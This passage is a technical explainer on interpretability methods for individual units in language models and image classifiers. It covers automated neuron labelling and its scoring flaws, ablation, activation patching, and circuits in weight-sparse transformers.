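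Fan and colleagues tried to do without the classifier. Nobody knows which units are correct for "noun", so they measured how well each ranking method agreed with the others. They merged the top units from all the methods into one list, giving more weight to higher-ranked units, and calculated each method's IoU with that list. For parts of speech in BERT, the table compares this IoU with the accuracy of a classifier that used each method's top 30 units.

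| Ranking method | Agreement with the merged list | Accuracy with 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless (difference between averages) | 0.53 | 92% |
| Classifier with absolute-value penalty | 0.47 | 93% |
| IoU between active tokens and labelled tokens | 0.37 | 91% |
| Classifier with squared penalty | 0.36 | 95% |
| Random order | 0.02 | 81% |

The method with the best accuracy has the worst agreement apart from the random order. Fan and colleagues think this is because the accuracy test uses a linear classifier, which favours rankings from similar classifiers. That is plausible, but agreement is biased too. Two of their methods differ only in one penalty term and shared up to 64% of their top units, so they raise each other's agreement scores. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a method would score low if it found good units that the others missed. Agreement is therefore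 more useful for spotting a method that has gone wrong than for choosing among good ones.

### Labels that language models write and score

Taggers exist for tense and parts of speech, but not for most of the things that units respond to. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and test labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and found the 20 that activated a neuron most. They gave GPT-4 the tokens of these texts with the neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short label. Then GPT-4, as a simulator, used only the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

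The procedure covered all 307,200 neurons, too many to label by hand. Most of the labels scored poorly, and according to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote. Scores also fell in later layers and, more steeply, in larger models. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. When Bills and colleagues adjusted weighted mixtures of neurons in that layer to maximize their scores, the average reached 0.718. Because they optimized the score itself, part of the gain may reflect weaknesses in the score.

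Bills and colleagues also used a version of the word-identity comparison. A lookup table stores the neuron's average activation on each token and uses it to predict the activation in new text, without a label or context. If the table predicts the neuron as well as the label does, the label adds nothing beyond a list of tokens. The comparison also helps find interesting neurons, because a neuron that the table predicts badly must depend on context. They report finding many of their less trivial neurons this way, including some that respond to similes.

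The choice of text for scoring is a serious weakness. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample might contain no activity to predict. The researchers therefore mixed texts with top activations and random texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an error this mix can miss. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five top texts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. So in about 199 out of 200 evaluations, the half-wrong label can get a perfect score.

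Huang and colleagues then took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and tested whether each neuron was active on text that fit its label, and whether text that activated the neuron fit the label. For the first test, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words and phrases that fit each label. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of them. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that an average of 50% of it fit the label. The mean F1 was 0.56, not much higher than the imaginary past-tense unit's 0.50.

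A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003". A person reading each neuron's top examples would probably have written the same labels.

The figures slightly understate how well the labels fit, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. A neuron could respond clearly to years and faintly to many other things, and the faint responses would count fully against the label. They also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the GPT-4 score. This doesn't show that the score is worthless, because all 300 neurons had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations in such a narrow range tend to be weak. The study does show that a high score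 doesn't guarantee an accurate label.

Combining neurons improved the fit but made the labels matter less. With a small classifier on a single neuron, F1 was 0.60 for the labelled neuron and 0.29 for a random one. With 16 neurons, F1 was 0.73 for those with the most similar labels and 0.69 for random ones. Fan and colleagues found the same with random units in BERT. Once a classifier has enough units, its success is little evidence that their labels are accurate.

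Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed that the sampling causes the problem. Correlation detected extra marks for 99.9% of units when they used all the data, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the unit's strongest activations. On units with a known function, correlation's score for telling correct labels from wrong ones dropped from 0.88 to 0.66. Adding near misses to the sample would help. For the neuron in Huang's example, that means including texts that contain "2001", regardless of how strongly the neuron activates on them.

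Shortcuts like these remain common because thorough scoring takes a lot of resources. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, writes each label from at most five top-activating samples. It tests the label on held-out positive samples and random negative ones, and treats F1 only as a rough guide to how far to trust the description. This caution is sensible because random negatives will rarely include near misses. In early results, adding heatmaps of the model's attention to the samples typically raised F1 by about 0.2. The features had not changed, so a label's score depends on what the labelling model is shown as well as on the unit.

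A scoring model may even do well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* is a 2026 paper on shortcuts that allow this in such evaluation data. For instance, if all the active texts came from one website and the random texts from many, the model could tell them apart by style alone. A simple control is to give the model a label from a different unit. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, the mean F1 dropped to zero, so their test doesn't have this problem.

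### Models with random weights

A label can also pass all these tests without describing anything the model learned. A unit with random weights may happen to be strongly active on "Tuesday" and on little else. "The word Tuesday" would be an accurate label with a high F1, even though the model was never trained. Label scores therefore need the same comparison with random copies of the model as the search for units does.

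Automatic scores seem to fail the comparison between trained and random models, judging by the title of a 2026 ICLR paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The labels can still be true, because an automatic score measures how well a short description predicts a unit's activations, and some units in a random model are easy to describe.

A high average score is therefore poor evidence that training has produced meaningful units. If the best past-tense unit in the trained model has an F1 of 0.50 and the best units in ten random copies have between 0.40 and 0.48, training isn't needed to explain most of the score. The comparison is more informative on words whose form doesn't show their tense. A random network also mixes context into its activations, but there is no reason to expect this to separate "Every week they cut prices" from "Last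 week they cut prices" and do the same for "put", "hit" and "set".

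## Testing whether the model uses the unit

A label can fit a unit almost perfectly even if the rest of the model ignores that unit. Label scores compare a unit's activations with the text, so they would stay the same if someone cut every connection leading out of the unit. To test whether the model uses the unit, researchers usually remove it while the model runs, set it to a chosen value, or copy in its value from another text.

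### Information that the model ignores

Units can carry information by accident, as even units with random weights do. Training rewards good predictions, so this information can stay in the trained model if it doesn't make predictions worse.

Suppose unit A is 1 on past-tense verbs and 0 on all other words, and the next layer computes 0 × A + 2 × B. Highlighting A's activation on each word would make it look like a perfect past-tense unit, but A has no effect on the next layer. The weights aren't always this easy to interpret. If the layer computes 2 × A − 2 × C, and C is an exact copy of A, both weights are large but the contributions always cancel. Removing A would leave −2 on every past-tense verb and probably damage the output, although tense had no effect before. Even a test that changes the unit can therefore mislead, which is a good reason to use more than one test.

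### Removing the unit

In an ablation, the researcher sets the unit's activation to a constant, usually zero or its average, on every token and runs the model on test sentences. If the model uses a supposed plural unit as its label suggests, it should make more mistakes on verbs with plural subjects. If everything else gets worse by the same amount, the unit matters, but the label doesn't explain why.

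A negative result is harder to interpret. The model may ignore the unit, or other units may supply the same information. Later layers also compute their activations from the altered vectors, so they may partly make up for the missing unit.

The choice of constant that replaces the activation also affects the result. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on plural subjects and 4 on everything else. Setting it to zero removes both the difference between 4 and 5 and the baseline of 4, which the later weights have adapted to. Setting it to its average, just over 4, removes little more than the difference.

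However, fixing a unit at its average can do more damage than fixing it at zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in an image classifier in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. The classifier's units used ReLU, which may explain the result. If a unit is at 10 on one input in 20 and at zero on the rest, its average is 0.5, a value it never takes.

### Two number units in an LSTM

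The clearest ablation result for single units in a language model comes from Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They tested a model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, on sentences such as "The boys near the car greet the guy". The model got a sentence right if it gave the correct verb form ("greet") a higher probability than the incorrect one ("greets"), so guessing would score about 50%.

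They then set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the test. Two units, 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives accuracy on 600 sentences of each type. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence type | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
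| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Removing unit 776 drops the model's accuracy to near chance when a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb. Removing unit 988 does the same when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. These drops are far too large to be luck, even for the largest effects among 1,300 units. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated their main findings in models trained from different starting weights.

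Each unit matters for only one kind of subject because of how it stores number. Unit 988 opens its input gate for a singular subject, stores a strongly negative value, and holds it until the verb. It stores little for a plural subject, so setting the unit to zero changes little. Unit 776 does the reverse. Colouring text by unit 988's memory would therefore highlight everything from a singular subject to its verb, including "near the cars", and a reader might well mistake it for a unit that tracks phrases.

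Removing either unit had hardly any effect on easy sentences, such as "The boy greets the guy". A researcher who had tested only these would have concluded that the model doesn't use the units. But Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that hold the number of the most recent noun, which is enough when that noun is the subject. Removing these ten together, with or without the two long-range units, lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of the same size.

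The short-range units can also make the model less accurate. In sentences like "The boys near Pat greet the guy", the full model was right 68.9% of the time, but only 39.9% of the time without unit 776. That is worse than guessing, probably because the remaining units follow the singular name. Lakretz and colleagues also found that the long-range units were almost always right, even when the model chose the wrong verb, and they suspect that the short-range units interfere. A number label can therefore fit a unit even in sentences where the model gets the number wrong.

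The measured effect of removing a unit depends on the test sentences as well as the unit. On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. The importance of unit 988 showed clearly only on sentences written so that the model would need it.

The weights support the same account without any ablation. Each number unit's output weights have one sign for singular verb forms and the opposite sign for plural ones. Lakretz and colleagues found no such pattern in two arbitrary units. Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its weights push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. By the LSTM equations, this preserves the stored number and keeps the nouns in between from overwriting it. The agreement mechanism thus includes at least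 three units, two that store the number and one that controls when they store it.

### Are readable units more important?

The two number units are both easy to interpret and important, but the two properties don't always go together. Morcos and colleagues tested this in three image classifiers. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of images:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

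Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class where that average is highest, and μ_rest is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit with μ_max = 6 and μ_rest = 2 has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that is active on only one class has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured the increase in error. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. They concluded that methods which focus on highly selective units may be misleading. This is a serious objection to highlighting, because researchers naturally show the units whose highlighting looks cleanest.

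Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging over all classes hides most of the damage. They studied classifiers that recognise places and objects. In a place classifier, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

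Picking the worst-hit class out of 365 is another search for a good match, so some large drops would occur by chance. But each class had 200 test images, so a 23-point drop in accuracy is 46 images. The classes that lost accuracy are also the ones we would expect from the highlighted images. In the same layer, ablating any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and ablating selective units tended to cause the largest drops in the worst-hit class.

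Zhou and colleagues confirmed the original finding about overall accuracy, so the two results are compatible. A unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its average importance but a fairly good guide to its importance for particular classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few, and some for none.

Suppose a unit in a language model helps predict only one word, which makes up 0.1% of a text. If removing the unit halves the model's probability for that word every time, the prediction error on that word rises by log 2, or 0.69, but the average error over the whole text rises by only 0.0007. The test should therefore measure the error on the words that the label is about, with other words as a control.

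A second criticism, made in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), is that ablating a unit tests whether a trained network uses it, not whether the network needed to learn such a unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos that tested this need by penalising selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) qualifies this result, finding that selective units do matter in the first stages of training.

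Most of this debate concerns image classes, and Morcos and colleagues say they did not test selectivity for features. A past-tense unit responds to something closer to a feature than to a class, but the objection is still a good reason to run the ablation rather than assume its result.

### Setting the unit to a chosen value

Removing a unit can make the output worse in many ways, so setting it to a particular value is a more specific test. If a unit represents tense, giving it the value it usually has on present-tense verbs should produce a present-tense verb and ideally change nothing else. If the tense does not change, it may be that the model does not use the unit, that other units still represent the old tense, or that the chosen value was too weak.

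Bau and colleagues used this method to control translations. They tagged the words of the source sentences and their translations for a property such as tense, and used an alignment program to match each source word to its translation. Then they ranked the encoder's units by how well each one predicted the property of the translated word. To change a word's translation, they ran the encoder, replaced the top units' activations on that word, and ran the decoder. They counted the change as a success if the word's new translation had the desired property.

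The replacement value is

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the property they change from, μ₂ is its average for the property they change to, and β sets the strength. With the averages defined in this way, β has to be negative to move the unit towards the target. If μ₁ is −0.4 for the past and μ₂ is 0.6 for the present, β = −1 gives 0.6, and β = −2 gives 1.6, well past the usual present-tense value. A positive β would move the unit further into the past.

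The method worked best for tense. The table gives the results for an English–Spanish model when Bau and colleagues changed a single unit.

| Change | New tense | Old tense | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 820 (67%) | 85 (7%) | 9 (1%) | 311 (25%) | 1,225 |
| Present to past | 1,586 (49%) | 256 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 1,363 (42%) | 3,235 |

The original tense rarely survived in either direction, so this one unit clearly has a strong effect on tense. In most failures, the word no longer matched any past or present verb in the translation. Bau and colleagues call these a partial success. Some may be, for example if the translation uses an infinitive, but a garbled translation would be counted the same way.

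At the best setting for tense, the translations lost about 2 BLEU points. Part of this loss is unavoidable. The human reference translations keep the original tense, so every verb that changes as intended counts as an error.

The best success rate was 37% for number and 21% for gender, each with five units. Changing more units did not help. Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender are spread over more units than tense. This is plausible, but Spanish itself may explain much of the result for gender. The decoder can change tense by using another form of the same verb, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so it has to find a different noun to change gender. In one example, the translation of "The interested parties" changed from "Las partes interesadas" to a phrase with "partidos", which changed the meaning as well as the gender because "partidos" usually means political parties.

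Larger changes to a unit can also break the translation. When Bau and colleagues set a number unit to 0.125, "The interested parties" became "La parte interesada", which is correctly singular. At 0.5 it became "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular but nonsense.

Some of the successful changes to tense needed values far outside the range of an LSTM unit's output, which always lies between −1 and 1. The French example used −20 and the Chinese one −50. These examples, which Bau and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, show that the decoder's weights connect the unit to tense, but not that the unit's normal activations are large enough to determine it. The Spanish example is more convincing, because setting the unit to zero was enough to turn "supported" into the present tense.

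### Copying the value from another text

Activation patching avoids unrealistic values by taking them from a real text. The researcher runs two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, then reruns one of them, replacing a unit's activation with the one recorded on the other prompt. If the output moves towards that of the other prompt, the unit carries some of the difference between the two prompts.

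The direction of copying can matter when the answer depends on more than one unit. Suppose units A and B are both 1 on the first prompt and both 0 on the second, and the model answers "yes" if at least one of them is 1. Copying A's value from the first prompt into the second changes the answer to "yes", so A is enough on its own. Copying it from the second into the first leaves the answer at "yes", because B is still 1. If the model instead needs both units to be 1, only copying from the second prompt into the first changes the answer. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss a unit that affects the answer.

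The best-known example of patching a single neuron began at a 48-hour hackathon, where researchers studied how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on a word that the model hasn't produced yet. On a prompt about picking an apple, GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made "a" more likely than "an".

They first located the layer where the prediction shifted towards "an". A transformer turns its final residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Applying the same calculation to the residual stream after an earlier layer shows roughly what the model would predict if it ended there. Up to layer 30, the scores gradually shifted towards "a". After the MLP of layer 31, the score for "an" jumped relative to that for "a".

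Then they patched. They ran the lemon prompt, copied in activations from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the original difference came back:

recovery = (d_patched − d_lemon) / (d_apple − d_lemon)

Here d is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". If d is 2 on the apple prompt, −2 on the lemon prompt and 0 after patching, the recovery is 50%. Only MLP layers 0 and 31 stood out, and layer 0 is important for almost everything in GPT-2. Copying the whole MLP of layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference.

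The neurons within one MLP layer don't feed into each other, so the researchers could also patch them one by one. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, slightly more than patching the whole layer. The other neurons in the layer therefore made no net contribution to the choice, though they may have had individual effects that cancelled out.

The neuron's output weights are consistent with this result. Its output vector w_out has a much higher dot product with the vector for "an" than with the vectors for ordinary words such as "any" and "had", and no other neuron has such a high dot product with "an". This makes it a next-token neuron of the kind Neo and colleagues looked for, and it makes the model more likely to predict "an" whenever it activates.

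The researchers also ran about 10 million tokens of mixed text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. Activation and prediction matched less closely for another neuron, whose output vector fits "though". That neuron also promotes "however", so it is often active when "though" isn't the top prediction. A label based only on its output weights would have been too simple.

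This is strong evidence that a single neuron can matter a great deal for a single word. But half the difference on the apple prompt remained, a few other neurons also have fairly high products with "an", and the patching result comes from one pair of prompts.

Patching also can't detect anything the two prompts have in common. Both fruit prompts need an article, so the neurons that prepare for one have similar activations on both, and copying them changes nothing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a task about computer code. The two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching completely missed the part of the model that copies the name. Holding activations at their average over a large body of text did detect it.

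### A hundred neurons for verb agreement

Researchers studying current transformers test groups of neurons as well as single ones. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 MLP neurons to reproduce Llama's choice of verb form almost perfectly, but about 100 were enough to control it. For each group, they first fixed all the other MLP neurons at their averages to see whether the group was enough, then fixed the group itself to see whether the model could do without it.

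Both scores start from m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one:

faithfulness = (m_group − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

In these formulas, m_all is the value for the intact model, m_none the value with all the MLP neurons fixed, m_group the value with only the group running normally, and m_rest the value with only the group fixed. Suppose m_all is 5, m_none is 1, m_group is 4.6 and m_rest is 1.2. The group's faithfulness is then 0.9 and its completeness is 0.05. A perfect score is 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

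The second score, completeness, checks for compensation. A group could be enough on its own while a second group does the same job, as with the short-range and long-range units in the LSTM. The rest of the model would then still get the verb right without the first group, and the completeness score would be high.

Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two separate components, so their count of 100 may include fewer than 100 different neurons. The attention heads also keep running throughout, so these neurons can't produce agreement by themselves.

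These results favour small groups over single units. If 100 neurons shared the effect equally, removing one would change the model's preference by about 1%, which would almost never change the verb. In practice some neurons matter more than others, but a negative ablation result for one of them would still be unsurprising. A researcher who had coloured text by that neuron could easily conclude that the model does not use it.

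A single neuron can still determine the outcome of a narrower step. On the question about the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large effect and sorted 23 of them into six groups by their labels. They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, while changing the "state" group didn't affect the top answer. The single neuron that can switch the answer from a capital to a state is in the "say a capital" group, and its label describes the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. They multiplied this neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2, a gentler test than Bau and colleagues' value of −50.

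### Closing a quotation with two neurons

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to make such groups small enough to understand completely. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model can less easily spread a concept over many neurons.

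For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both single and double opening marks. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
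2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. A component can be a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Keeping only the circuit preserves the model's performance on the task, and removing it from an otherwise intact model severely damages that performance.

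Neither neuron can do the job alone. The first locates the mark but doesn't distinguish the two types, and the second supplies the type but needs the attention head to carry it to the end of the string. Unlike the 2015 quotation cell, which stayed active throughout the quotation, neither neuron needs to stay active inside the string, because attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens. Coloured text would show both neurons responding to the opening mark. A researcher who searched this model for a unit that represents "inside a quotation" might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't keep track of quotations.

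Gao and colleagues put a second circuit, which counts nested brackets, through a harder test. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did similarly capable models with ordinary weights. Correctly predicting a new mistake is much stronger evidence than explaining sentences the researcher has already seen.

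The quotation circuit may still be unusually neat. On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error, so an ordinary model probably needs many more than two neurons for the same task. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. Some neurons in sparse models still take part in several tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

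Gao and colleagues also made a first attempt to extend the result to an ordinary model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, and linear maps that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they changed the number that represents the type of quotation mark from its double-mark value to its single-mark value, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply, so the model does use the type of mark. But the translated change altered many of the ordinary model's numbers at once, so colouring any single unit could easily miss how it represents the type of mark.
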